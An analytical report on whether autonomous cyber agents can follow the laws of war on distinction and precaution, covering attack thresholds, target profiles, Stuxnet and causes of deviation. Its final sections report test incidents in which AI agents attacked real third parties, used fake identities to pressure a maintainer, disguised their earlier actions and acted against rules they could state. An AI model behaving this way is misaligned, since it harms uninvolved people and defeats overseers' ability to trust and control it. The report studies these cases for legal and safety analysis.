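# Can autonomous cyber agents obey the laws of war on distinction and precaution when their targeting instructions are imperfect?

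## The rules on targeting and what a cyber agent is

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight it. Attackers must aim only at military targets (distinction) and take all feasible care to spare civilians (precaution). The diplomats who put these duties into their modern treaty form in 1977 had human attackers in mind. Armed forces have since begun to consider handing some attacks to cyber agents, which are software that plans and carries out operations through computer networks without real-time human control.

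Suppose an operator (the state body that launches the agent, and the people in it who set its task) orders an agent to disable an enemy's air-defence network and to leave everything civilian alone. The order is lawful, but it may fail in practice because its wording misses a case, because training left the agent with a flaw, or because the operator loses the ability to stop the agent. If the agent then knocks out a hospital's network, did the state break the law? And if its officers knew beforehand that this could happen, could they lawfully launch the agent?

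### When the law applies and whom it binds

The targeting rules apply only in armed conflict, which includes fighting between two states and sustained fighting between a state and an organised armed group. They do not apply to peacetime espionage, although a spy service that breaks into a foreign ministry may violate that country's criminal law and perhaps its sovereignty.

According to Bobenrieth and Watts (2024) in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, the prevailing view, which the United States shares, is that the law of war covers wartime cyber operations and that a cyber operation can be enough to start an armed conflict. Lawyers once disputed whether the law applied to computer networks at all, but the paper describes that question as largely settled. The law, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), still applies when a cyber operation uses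 AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes and interprets IHL, holds that IHL applies to all means and methods of warfare, and its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI includes cyber operations among the uses of AI.

The duties fall on states and people, not on software, which no court can convict. The Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, published *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), in which a panel of lawyers concluded that because machines carry no legal liability, the humans who use AI in cyber operations have to plan for machine error earlier and more often than before. The law can also hold commanders criminally responsible for breaches by their subordinates that they knew about or should have known about. An agent is hardly a subordinate in the sense the drafters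 meant, but the panel still thought that a commander who uses an agent must weigh the risks and stay reasonably aware of what it does. Nor can a state shift its duties onto the company that built the model. Asking whether "the agent" complied with IHL therefore always means asking what the people behind it knew when they launched it and what they could have done.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

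Most of the targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Four of its articles matter most:

- Article 48 obliges the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives.
- Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, and it contains the rule of proportionality: nobody may launch an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
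- Article 52 forbids attacks on civilian objects, and defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage.
- Article 57 obliges attackers to take precautions, which include checking that the target is military, choosing means that keep civilian harm down, and calling an attack off if the target turns out to be civilian.

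Distinction and proportionality are separate rules that are easy to confuse. Aiming at a civilian server breaks the rule of distinction, however small the damage. But an attacker who aims at a military server may well comply with both rules, even if they expect the attack to take a few civilian websites offline.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so it is bound by customary law rather than by the treaty. Customary law consists of the rules that states follow in the belief that they have to, and it applies whether or not a state has joined a treaty. Klaudia Klonowska's account of an expert workshop in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) treats the duty of distinction in Articles 48 and 52 as custom, and few would disagree. Lawyers generally regard proportionality and the core of the precautions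 the same way. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, the main reference for American military lawyers, makes distinction and proportionality mandatory for cyber attacks, and its general chapter on hostilities uses the word "must" for precautions in attack. But Bobenrieth and Watts point out that the manual often repeats the Protocol's language without indicating whether a given provision reflects custom. The three duties are therefore well established for the United States, but the status of Article 57's detailed requirements is less certain.

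### Which cyber operations count as attacks

Nearly all of these rules apply to attacks, which Article 49(1) defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This definition is easy to apply to a bomb but very hard to apply to software that deletes a file or locks a screen. Everyday usage doesn't help, because journalists use "cyber attack" for website defacement and stolen passwords, which the US manual places below the legal threshold.

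Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, arranges the competing views from narrow to broad in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026). The table follows that order and adds the positions of some states.

| What the operation does | Who counts it as an attack |
|---|---|
| Kills, injures or causes physical damage | Practically everyone with a public position; Israel stops here |
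| Stops a system working until someone replaces physical parts | The majority of the Tallinn Manual experts; Ukraine |
| Stops a system working, though software alone can restore it | A minority of the Tallinn Manual experts; France, even when the loss is temporary |
| Corrupts or deletes data while the system keeps working | Several states that treat data as an object |

A state could in principle hold that no cyber operation is an attack, on the grounds that typing commands is not violence. Liivoja knows of nobody who defends this view publicly, though some of the states that refuse to discuss the subject may privately hold it.

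The Tallinn Manual 2.0 is an international expert group's study of how existing law applies to cyber operations. Neither NATO nor any state has endorsed it, but governments often draw on it. All the experts agreed that a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. They disagreed about operations that only stop a machine from working, but most held that this counts as damage if restoring the machine's function requires new physical components.

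Whether a cyber operation counts as an attack can depend on what it takes to repair the damage. Hours before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, for example, Russia used wiper malware (code that erases what a device needs to run) against the modems and routers of Viasat, a satellite company that provided internet connections to much of the country. On the Tallinn majority's view, a modem has suffered an attack if its owner has to throw it away, but not if it works again after a technician reloads its software, even if the owner was offline for just as long. France would count both, because its armed forces ministry's only test is whether the target has stopped providing its service, "whether temporarily or permanently, reversible or not".

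The American position is less clear. According to the Lieber Institute panel's report, by Emily Bobenrieth, the US manual takes its test from a different body of law, which governs when states may resort to force: a cyber operation is an attack if the same effects, produced by ordinary physical means, would amount to a use of force. A year earlier, Bobenrieth and Watts had found no criteria specific to cyber operations in the manual's discussion of wartime attacks, except that operations with reversible or temporary effects are not attacks. The two accounts are compatible, but they leave many operations unclassified, and an American officer and a French one could disagree about whether the same two-day outage was an attack.

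The rule of distinction protects civilian objects, so whether it covers a database depends on whether data counts as an object. Most of the Tallinn experts thought it does not, because data is intangible and falls outside the plain meaning of "object". They did agree that an operation against data is an attack if it foreseeably leads to physical destruction, as when someone alters a turbine's settings so that it shakes itself apart. On this view, wiping a land registry would not be an attack, a result that a growing number of lawyers find absurd in societies that depend on records.

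Some of the experts in Klonowska's account for the Lieber Institute propose compromises. One separates "process data", which would include an AI model, from "content data", such as the material used to train it. Another protects only essential data. Klonowska calls this second proposal impractical because someone would have to decide when a dataset stops being essential and loses its protection. That seems right, and the problem is worse for an agent, which would have to decide during an operation about files it has not encountered before.

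The size of the problem depends largely on which of these views is adopted, because a cyber agent that misbehaves will mostly affect data and software. On the Israeli view, much of that falls outside the rule of distinction, so an agent could scramble a city's civilian records without its operator having attacked anything. On the broadest view, nearly every serious mistake involves an attack on a civilian object.

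The Lieber Institute panel thought the use of AI perhaps doesn't affect whether an operation counts as an attack, since every version of the test is based on consequences and not on the tool. Workshop participants were less united. Some saw AI as only a change of degree, while others wanted to keep the question open as the systems improve. Even a test of consequences is hard to apply when the agent picks its own method, because the Tallinn wording depends on what one can reasonably expect, and the operator has to judge that before launch. The operator may not know whether the enemy's routers will reboot or need replacing, and so may not know whether the order is for an attack.

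### What still applies below the threshold

The law still restricts operations that fall short of an attack. The US manual allows them to target civilians or civilian objects only where military necessity calls for it. Bobenrieth and Watts add that under the Hague Regulations of 1907, a force may destroy or seize enemy property only if the necessities of war imperatively demand it. Locking an enemy out of its own files looks much like seizure, but whether it legally is seizure depends on what "control" and "property" mean for something intangible, and the manual contains no guidance on either.

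The most contested duty is in Article 57(1), which obliges the parties to take "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of "military operations". Lawyers who apply it only to attacks note that the article is titled "Precautions in attack" and that the paragraphs after it deal with attacks. The ICRC and a growing body of scholarship read it more broadly. The text somewhat favours the broad reading, because the drafters wrote "attacks" in the next paragraph and could have done so here. American doctrine leans towards the narrow reading. On the interpretation of the US manual that Bobenrieth and Watts prefer, precautions are compulsory only for attacks, and in other operations a commander "should" take care but need not.

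This matters little for most weapons, since a missile, for example, does very little before it explodes. But a cyber agent may spend weeks inside other people's networks before it does anything that would legally count as an attack.

### What makes software a cyber agent

These systems have several names, among them "autonomous cyber capabilities" and "agentic AI", and definitions differ in how capable a system must be. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) defines agentic AI as agents that pursue complex goals, and interact with each other, with minimal human supervision. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* concerns much more powerful systems, able to run campaigns that now take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. This report uses "cyber agent" for both. The legally important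 feature is that no human is directing the software at the moment it acts.

That much was true of some older malware, which followed fixed instructions such as "if this condition holds, do A; otherwise do B". The standard example is Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009. It spread by itself, but it stayed dormant on any computer that lacked a particular piece of Siemens control software, and its makers built in a self-destruct mechanism. It still reached computers in other countries, but a lawyer working with a competent engineer could have read the conditions in advance and worked out what the code would do on a given kind of machine.

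A learning agent has no such list to read. Its behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, and in current systems usually from a large language model that works out its next step from what it has just found. Nobody can point to the line of code that determines what it will do with an unfamiliar server. It can also change while it runs. The workshop participants worried about malware that uses generative AI to rewrite itself, because its makers may struggle to foresee the results. Fixed code tends to fail when the network differs from the plan, as an enemy's network nearly always does. A learning agent is useful because it can adapt to such differences, but this flexibility also lets it respond in ways its operator didn't intend.

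In a typical operation, the agent surveys the target's systems from outside and looks for a weakness. It gets in, then moves from machine to machine until it finds what its operator sent it for. There it may copy data, alter it or put a system out of action. After each step it checks the result and, if the step failed, tries something else. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, see this loop as the real break with earlier tools, which helped a human attacker with separate tasks.

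The US manual lists mapping a network, securing access to key points in it and planting code for later use as examples of operations that may not amount to attacks. The strictest rules may therefore govern only the last step of a cyber operation. But much of the risk to civilians comes earlier, because the machines an agent passes through on the way to a military target are overwhelmingly civilian.

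Agents can get quite far through this sequence alone, and they got further during 2026. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April, became the first to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. It struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. By November the whole sequence had appeared outside the laboratory. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that Google's analysts had found a system that compared versions of widely used software before and after security fixes, inferred the flaw behind each fix, wrote code to exploit it and ran that code, with no human involved at any stage.

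### From espionage to war

The first large campaign of this kind to become public was espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into hacking for the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Humans picked the targets, and the AI then did 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to the Just Security article. It found and tested weaknesses, wrote its own exploit code, collected passwords, installed back doors, and extracted private data, which it sorted by intelligence value.

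The targeting rules did not apply to this campaign, because there was no armed conflict between China and the victims' countries and the purpose was theft. Even if there had been a war, most lawyers would not have called the campaign an attack, since copying files damages nothing and stops nothing from working. The campaign is evidence that by late 2025 a state's hackers could give an agent a list of targets and leave most of the remaining work to it.

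In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) disclosed the closest case to wartime use, among activity the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, whose conduct matched that of a unit Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026) describes how the hackers stole the software development kit for a military drone's vision system and used Claude to reverse-engineer it. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) adds that agents worked at nearly every stage and did some tasks autonomously. The agents monitored for signs that security products had recognised the group's malware, then modified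 and rebuilt it without waiting for a person.

Russia and Ukraine are at war, so IHL applies here. But the agents reportedly spied on a drone manufacturer, which is not an attack under any of the mainstream views. To reach a few people connected to Ukraine, the same hackers also broke into at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers, rerouted guests' traffic and tried to infect their devices. If the duty of constant care covers every military operation, including those short of an attack, and if the hotel operation counts as one, those responsible should have considered the other guests.

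Other reports from 2026 are weaker evidence. Google tied its fully automated case to Russian speakers but named no state, and the apparent targets were French media, entertainment and education websites, which does not suggest a military operation. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* covered an Iran-linked adversary that used Claude to try to target US naval forces, which may not have involved a cyber agent. The Just Security article describes cyber operations as an important supplement to the American military actions in Iran and Venezuela, without attributing them to agents. As of early December 2026, there is no clear public case of a cyber agent carrying out an attack, in the legal sense, during an armed conflict. Such attacks may have gone unreported, because states classify their cyber operations, and Anthropic could report on the Russian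 group only because the group was using Anthropic's product.

Interest in offensive agents is publicly documented. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the US pledged to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption. By October, Army Cyber Command, which runs the US Army's network operations, had "mapped out" a whole defensive team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). A week later, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reported on documents that the command had circulated to possible contractors. They describe an early-stage programme, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, for agents that would "autonomously navigate infrastructures" and identify and neutralise targets.

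Whether "neutralising" a target counts as an attack depends on what the word means. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) summarises Biddle's reporting for The Intercept, which includes a question-and-answer document on the programme. According to the document, the programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and neutralising could mean disabling a threat "completely or temporarily", or deleting it. A temporary shutdown is not an attack under the US manual but is one under the French view. A complete shutdown might be an attack under both, depending on what it takes to restore the system. The Intercept asked Army Cyber Command how it would keep the software from causing inadvertent damage, and got no reply.

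## How a military target is described to a cyber agent

An officer planning to disable an enemy's air-defence network first judges that particular servers help the enemy fight and that disabling them now would bring a real military advantage. An agent can't search a network for "military advantage", so someone has to turn that judgement into a target profile, which is the set of observable features by which the agent recognises what it may attack. The agent then compares each machine it finds with the profile and treats a close enough match as a target.

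Physical weapons have for decades identified targets by matching them to a description of their features. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from October 2025 reissued in March 2026, includes among its examples the shape, radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. A cyber agent would instead look at a machine's operating system and installed software, its name and network address, the accounts on it, and the other machines it exchanges data with.

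The safest target profile is a list of specific machines, such as a dozen servers that officers have checked one by one, and the agent only has to find those. A general profile describes a class of machines, such as "servers running the enemy's air-defence software", and the agent may attack members of the class that no human has looked at. If the agent is built on a language model, the operator can describe the target in a sentence of ordinary English. The agent then works out which features to look for, so there may be no written profile for a lawyer to check.

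Something can go wrong at every step. The profile may not fit the legal definition of a military objective, the sensor may misread the features, the software may trigger when it shouldn't, or the strike may miss the object identified. The ICRC treats all four as parts of a weapon's reliability. But better software can't fix a bad profile, because an agent that applies its profile perfectly will still hit civilian machines if the profile describes them.

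### The test for a military objective

Article 52(2) defines a military objective by a two-part test. The object must contribute effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Anything that fails either part is a civilian object.

The threshold for an effective contribution is fairly low. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of drone strikes in March 2026, the contribution must be actual and discernible, not hypothetical. Lawyers disagree about how closely the contribution must be connected to the fighting. The US manual does not require a "direct" or "proximate" contribution, but a study group of the International Law Association wanted a proximate link.

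A data centre that processes military intelligence clearly qualifies as a military target, but one that only holds personnel files on the park rangers of the US Army Corps of Engineers does not, because the rangers have nothing to do with military operations. An agent might struggle to tell the two apart, because the rangers' server could have an army name, sit on an army network and accept army log-ins. A target profile built on those features would match it.

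Military advantage is harder still to observe from inside a network, because it depends on the attacker's plans and on what else is happening in the war. An air-defence server may matter a great deal on the night of an air raid, but not at all once the enemy has moved its missiles elsewhere. According to the Just Security analysis, disabling a data centre still brings a definite but limited advantage if the enemy keeps copies of the data in other centres. An agent might detect the copying, but it could hardly work out how much its own side would gain from delaying the enemy. The commander therefore has to settle this part of the test before launch, for every machine the agent might hit and for as long as it runs.

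The four grounds for an effective contribution differ a lot in how much of them an agent can detect:

| Ground | Physical example | What an agent could observe in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Nature: the object is inherently military | A tank or a military radar | Weapons software or military protocols that civilians don't use |
| Location: its position matters to the fighting | A hill | Its place in the network, such as the only link between two bases |
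| Use: the enemy is using it now | A hotel housing troops | Accounts, files and traffic, unless the enemy encrypts them |
| Purpose: the enemy intends to use it | A bridge that troops are about to cross | Very little, unless the agent finds the enemy's plans |

Targets that are military by nature are the easiest to profile, but few computers qualify on that ground. A radar's controller may run software that no hospital would install, but the server that stores the radar's data is probably a commercial machine that a bank would also buy. Location is hard to apply as a criterion to networks, and most lawyers would probably classify a router that links two bases as military by use rather than by location.

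### Why use and purpose are hard to profile

The ICRC thinks autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature. People who launch an autonomous weapon do not know which object will trigger it, or when, so they have to be sure at launch that anything it could strike will satisfy both parts of Article 52(2) at the moment of the strike. The ICRC's paper is mainly about physical weapons, but the same reasoning applies to cyber agents.

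A target profile can realistically be limited to military objectives when the target is an enemy submarine, which stays military throughout its working life and has a sonar signature that a merchant ship is unlikely to match. This is much less realistic for a civilian truck that the army has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front. The truck is a military objective only while the army uses it that way, and a weapon that looks for such trucks may well find similar ones full of fleeing civilians. Objects that are military because of their intended future use are harder still, since the clues to an enemy's intentions are too varied to write into a general profile. The ICRC therefore doubts that users could keep an autonomous weapon to lawful targets if its profile covered anything besides objects that are military by nature. It wants a treaty that limits these weapons to such objects.

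No such treaty exists, and states are free to reject the ICRC's reading of the current law. The cyber case also raises a fair objection to that reading, because an agent inside a server can open files, read duty rosters and check who logged in that morning, whereas a missile's sensor picks up a shape or a source of heat. These records are direct evidence of how a target is used, and probably better evidence than many human targeting teams get. But the agent usually has to break in to obtain them, and somebody still has to decide whether they show that the target makes an effective contribution to military action. The ICRC insists that a human make that decision, which is possible if the agent reports what it found and waits. If the agent acts on its own reading of the evidence, its operator has in effect delegated the legal judgement to it.

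The ICRC's limit to targets that are military by nature would also restrict an attacker much more in cyberspace than on land. A battlefield has plenty of tanks, but an army's logistics database and email run on ordinary servers, so an agent under this limit could attack little besides weapons controllers.

### When the agent or its operator is unsure

If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes for military action, Article 52(3) also requires the attacker to presume that it is not. The US manual likewise requires commanders to presume that objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Both rules would seem to apply to a rented server in a commercial data centre.

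Neither rule specifies how much doubt is too much. According to the Just Security article, the level of doubt an attacker may accept depends on the value of the target, the chance of success, and the harm to civilians if the attacker has picked the wrong object.

A fixed confidence threshold, such as attacking whenever the agent is more than 95 percent confident, fits this rule badly, though programmers would naturally choose one. A matching machine that shares hardware with an intensive-care unit calls for more certainty than one in an isolated bunker. The confidence score may also measure the wrong thing, because it typically estimates how well a machine fits the profile, and a machine can fit the profile without being a military objective. A cautious operator would at least set the agent not to attack by default, so that missing information never counts in favour of an attack.

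Attackers must also try to resolve their doubts. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) treats the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target as customary law that binds every state. Several states declared when they joined the Protocol that they would judge commanders on the information available at the time. This gives some protection to an officer who decides in good faith with incomplete information. But as Blank argues in *The Law of Armed Conflict*, commanders who lose their usual surveillance tools must still verify targets with whatever they have left. The same should hold for an operator whose agent loses its link to the intelligence database mid-mission.

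Agents have an advantage over bombs because they can inspect a target before attacking it. Iranian state television described the strikes on the Amazon data centres as a way to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military. The Just Security article points out that the attacker has to establish that role before striking. In *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities*, Schmitt (2022), who directed the project behind the Tallinn Manual, argues that the law requires an attacker to verify a target with cyber tools if it has them and can feasibly use them. On that view, a state with a capable agent might have to use it to inspect the target even before an air strike.

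### Dual-use servers

Much of the uncertainty comes from dual-use objects, which serve military and civilian users at once. Armed forces increasingly rent computing power from commercial cloud companies. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) observes that the data centres that support a country's hospitals might also host its military's targeting algorithms. An attacker can rarely tell from outside whether they do. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, yet there is no public evidence that any of Iran's enemies used those buildings for military purposes. A data centre's location is also a poor guide to who uses it. Israeli military intelligence reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers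 in the Netherlands.

Whether an attacker may disable a data centre is disputed even when the attacker knows that the enemy's army rents part of it. Under what Schmitt calls the prevailing interpretation, any military use, however slight, makes the whole object a military objective, or at least every part that cannot easily be separated from the rest. The military manuals of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Denmark treat objects with both military and civilian uses as entirely military.

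States and lawyers who share this starting point still disagree about whether the proportionality assessment should count the loss of a target's civilian use. The United States and Israel leave it out, at least when the object is indivisible, so an attacker weighs only harm to people and to things outside the target. The ICRC would count it. Robert Kolb and Margaux Germanier side with the ICRC in the Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* (2025). They found only two known cyber attacks that threatened blast-like damage to a target's surroundings, whereas attacks that stop the target itself from serving civilians are common. In June 2024, for example, a cyber attack on the systems behind blood services at London hospitals led to one death and 14 cases of moderate harm. If attackers could ignore the lost civilian function of a dual-use system, the proportionality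 rule would rarely restrict cyber attacks. That argument seems right to me, at least for networks.

Undersea cables carry over 95 percent of international data, and under the prevailing view even a small amount of military traffic makes a cable a lawful target. Schmitt has proposed a minimum level of military use, below which an object would stay civilian. This threshold is not current law, and an agent would find it hard to apply because it would have to measure the military share of traffic that is mostly encrypted.

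Cyber agents also raise the question of what counts as "the object", which bombs mostly do not. It could be the building, a rack, one physical server, or one of the dozens of virtual machines (simulated computers that share a server's hardware) running on that server. The American view treats the building as a unit because a drone can't burn one server and spare its neighbours. But a cyber agent can often shut down one customer's virtual machine and leave the rest running. When it can, the case for treating everything in the building as a single target looks weak, and a profile that describes "the data centre" is broader than necessary.

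The profile also depends on which economic objects the attacking state counts as military objectives. The United States is one of the few states to include "war-sustaining" objects, such as the oil exports that pay for an enemy's war. An American operator could therefore write a target profile for an oil company's loading system, which most other states would consider a civilian object.

### Shared addresses and decoys

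Network addresses are appealing in a profile because they are precise and easy to check, but they identify a place in a network, not who occupies it. Hundreds of websites can share one address, so an agent that floods or blocks it affects them all. Cloud companies also reassign addresses from one customer to another, sometimes within minutes, so an address that belonged to an army supply unit on Monday may belong to a clinic on Tuesday. Even with a list of individually approved servers, the agent therefore has to check something besides each machine's address before it acts.

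The enemy will also try to mislead the agent. Defenders commonly run decoys, machines that imitate valuable servers to attract and study intruders. An agent that disables a military decoy has mostly wasted its effort. Civilians face greater danger when false signals make a civilian machine fit the profile, or when military servers copy the names and software of civilian ones and so push the attacker towards a looser profile. The ICRC expects autonomous weapons to be less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because of such deception, and wants users to understand before launch how a system will react to it.

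### Stuxnet's tight profile

Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, shows how narrow a profile can be. According to slides by OMurchu (2010), an analyst at the security company Symantec, the worm looked for two models of Siemens industrial controller, then for a particular network card attached to the controller, and then for more than 33 occurrences of two specific codes in the controller's configuration. It injected its sabotage code only if all three checks passed. Later versions also had an expiry date of 24 June 2012, after which they stopped spreading.

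Stuxnet still spread widely. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, from February 2011, reported about 100,000 infected machines as of 29 September 2010. Roughly 60 percent were in Iran, leaving about 40,000 elsewhere, and the infected addresses came from more than 155 countries. The true total was probably higher, because Symantec could only count machines that contacted the worm's control servers.

Stuxnet had one set of conditions for spreading and another for doing damage. It copied itself to almost any vulnerable Windows computer it could reach through local networks and USB sticks, because its makers needed it to get onto machines with no internet connection. On nearly all of those computers, it found no matching industrial controller and sabotaged nothing. Under the mainstream views of what counts as an attack, infecting a computer that keeps working normally does not qualify, although the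 owners still had to remove the infection. An operator who wants to limit an agent's effects on civilians has to specify where it may spread as well as what it may disable.

The narrow profile took a lot of work. Symantec thought the attackers would have needed the plant's design documents and a replica of its equipment to test on, and that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months. With that profile, the worm had no legal judgement to make, because its makers had already chosen the plant and the code only had to recognise it. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, call Stuxnet arguably the first highly autonomous weapon, because it acted inside the plant without real-time instructions. But that autonomy did not extend to deciding what kind of thing was a target. Its makers also did not use it in an armed conflict, so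 it is an example of careful targeting but not a precedent for compliance with IHL.

### An invented data centre

Most agents will have looser profiles than Stuxnet's, and a small error rate can then produce many mistakes. In an invented example, a commercial data centre has 100,000 hosts (individual machines on its network). Fifty are servers that the enemy's air defence depends on, and hospitals use some of the others. The attacker's profile correctly flags 98 percent of the military servers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other hosts, so it flags 49 military servers and about 100 machines that are not targets.

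The agent correctly flags 49 of the 50 target servers, or 98 percent. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 99,950 hosts, or about 100, so about two out of three machines on its list are civilian. This is a base-rate effect, in which false matches can outnumber correct ones when targets are rare, even if the error rate among non-targets is tiny.

Now suppose the attacker has mapped the network and knows that all 50 servers are in one segment of 500 hosts. The agent uses the same profile but searches only that segment.

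| | Whole data centre | Mapped segment |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts searched | 100,000 | 500 |
| Military servers among them | 50 | 50 |
| Correct hits | 49 | 49 |
| False hits, on average | About 100 | 0.45 |
| Share of hits that are military | About 33% | About 99% |

The profile is no better than before, but the agent has far fewer chances to be wrong. If the errors are independent, the agent has about a 64 percent chance of flagging no civilian machines. For the same chance across the whole data centre, the attacker would need a profile that wrongly flagged about one host in 220,000.

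The doubt rule makes the difference legally important. In the wide search, a flagged machine is more likely to be civilian than military, so a flag alone can hardly justify an attack. A second check that relied on different evidence would help a great deal. If it had the same error rates as the first check and its mistakes were fully independent, it would cut the false hits from about 100 to 0.1 but miss one more military server.

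Real errors are rarely independent. If the profile relies on software that a hospital group has installed on all its machines, the agent may flag every one of them, and a second check that relies on the same software will confirm the mistake. The average of 100 false hits could then mean that the agent wrongly flags nothing in most data centres and a whole hospital network in one.

The segment's figures are also uncertain, even if the agent keeps to its profile, which agents do not always do. Machines near the military servers may belong to related customers and run similar software, so the agent could wrongly flag a larger share of civilian machines there than in the building as a whole. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent, it would hit four or five civilian hosts instead of fewer than one. If the map is wrong and ten of the 50 military servers sit outside the segment, the agent will miss them,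 and its operator will be tempted to widen the search.

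## How cyber agents come to depart from their instructions

An agent with a good target profile can still harm civilians if it does something its operator never asked for. While trying to reach an air-defence network, it might break into a software supplier because that is the easiest route, or continue after its operator has told it to stop. A deviation is any act outside what the operator instructed or meant. The cause of a deviation affects what the operator could have known before launch, and so may affect who is responsible for the harm.

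| Cause | What goes in | What goes wrong | What the operator would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or false instructions | An order that omits a case or misdescribes the network | The agent does something nobody ruled out, or attacks a machine that the order wrongly described as military | Often an apparently normal success |
| Flawed training | Scores that rewarded shortcuts | The agent breaks limits that it can state correctly | Good results, with the violations buried in the logs |
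| Manipulation | Text planted by the defender or a stranger | The agent treats that text as an order | Actions that match no order the operator gave |
| Influence from other agents | Messages from teammates | One agent's misconduct spreads | Many agents making the same unexpected move |
| Loss of control | A cut link, or copies out of the operator's reach | Nobody can correct the agent | Silence, or activity that ignores commands |

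Most of the evidence comes from tests in 2026, and several causes were usually at work at once.

### Instructions that miss a case

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking exercise. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in ten of the 122 runs and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

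In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

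AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. In some runs, a faulty prompt also misled the agent into believing it could not solve the exercise within its limits. A military order could easily leave out a similar instruction. For example, "Disable the air-defence network and leave everything civilian alone" does not obviously forbid tricking a civilian engineer into installing something.

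The gap explains only part of what happened, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported in October that the attack rate did not fall when the researchers told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. Similarly, in reasoning from the original run quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent judged that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was "genuinely real", but it still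 treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

A model's answers about a rule are therefore weak evidence of whether the model will follow it. A military lawyer could ask an agent whether a hospital's server is a lawful target, get the correct answer, and still not know what the agent would do halfway through a difficult operation.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains most of it, the lower rates give little assurance about how the models would behave in a real operation.

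Instructions can also be complete but false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real third parties during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access to the open internet. A military equivalent would be an order stating that everything in a network segment belongs to the enemy's army, when a clinic rents part of it.

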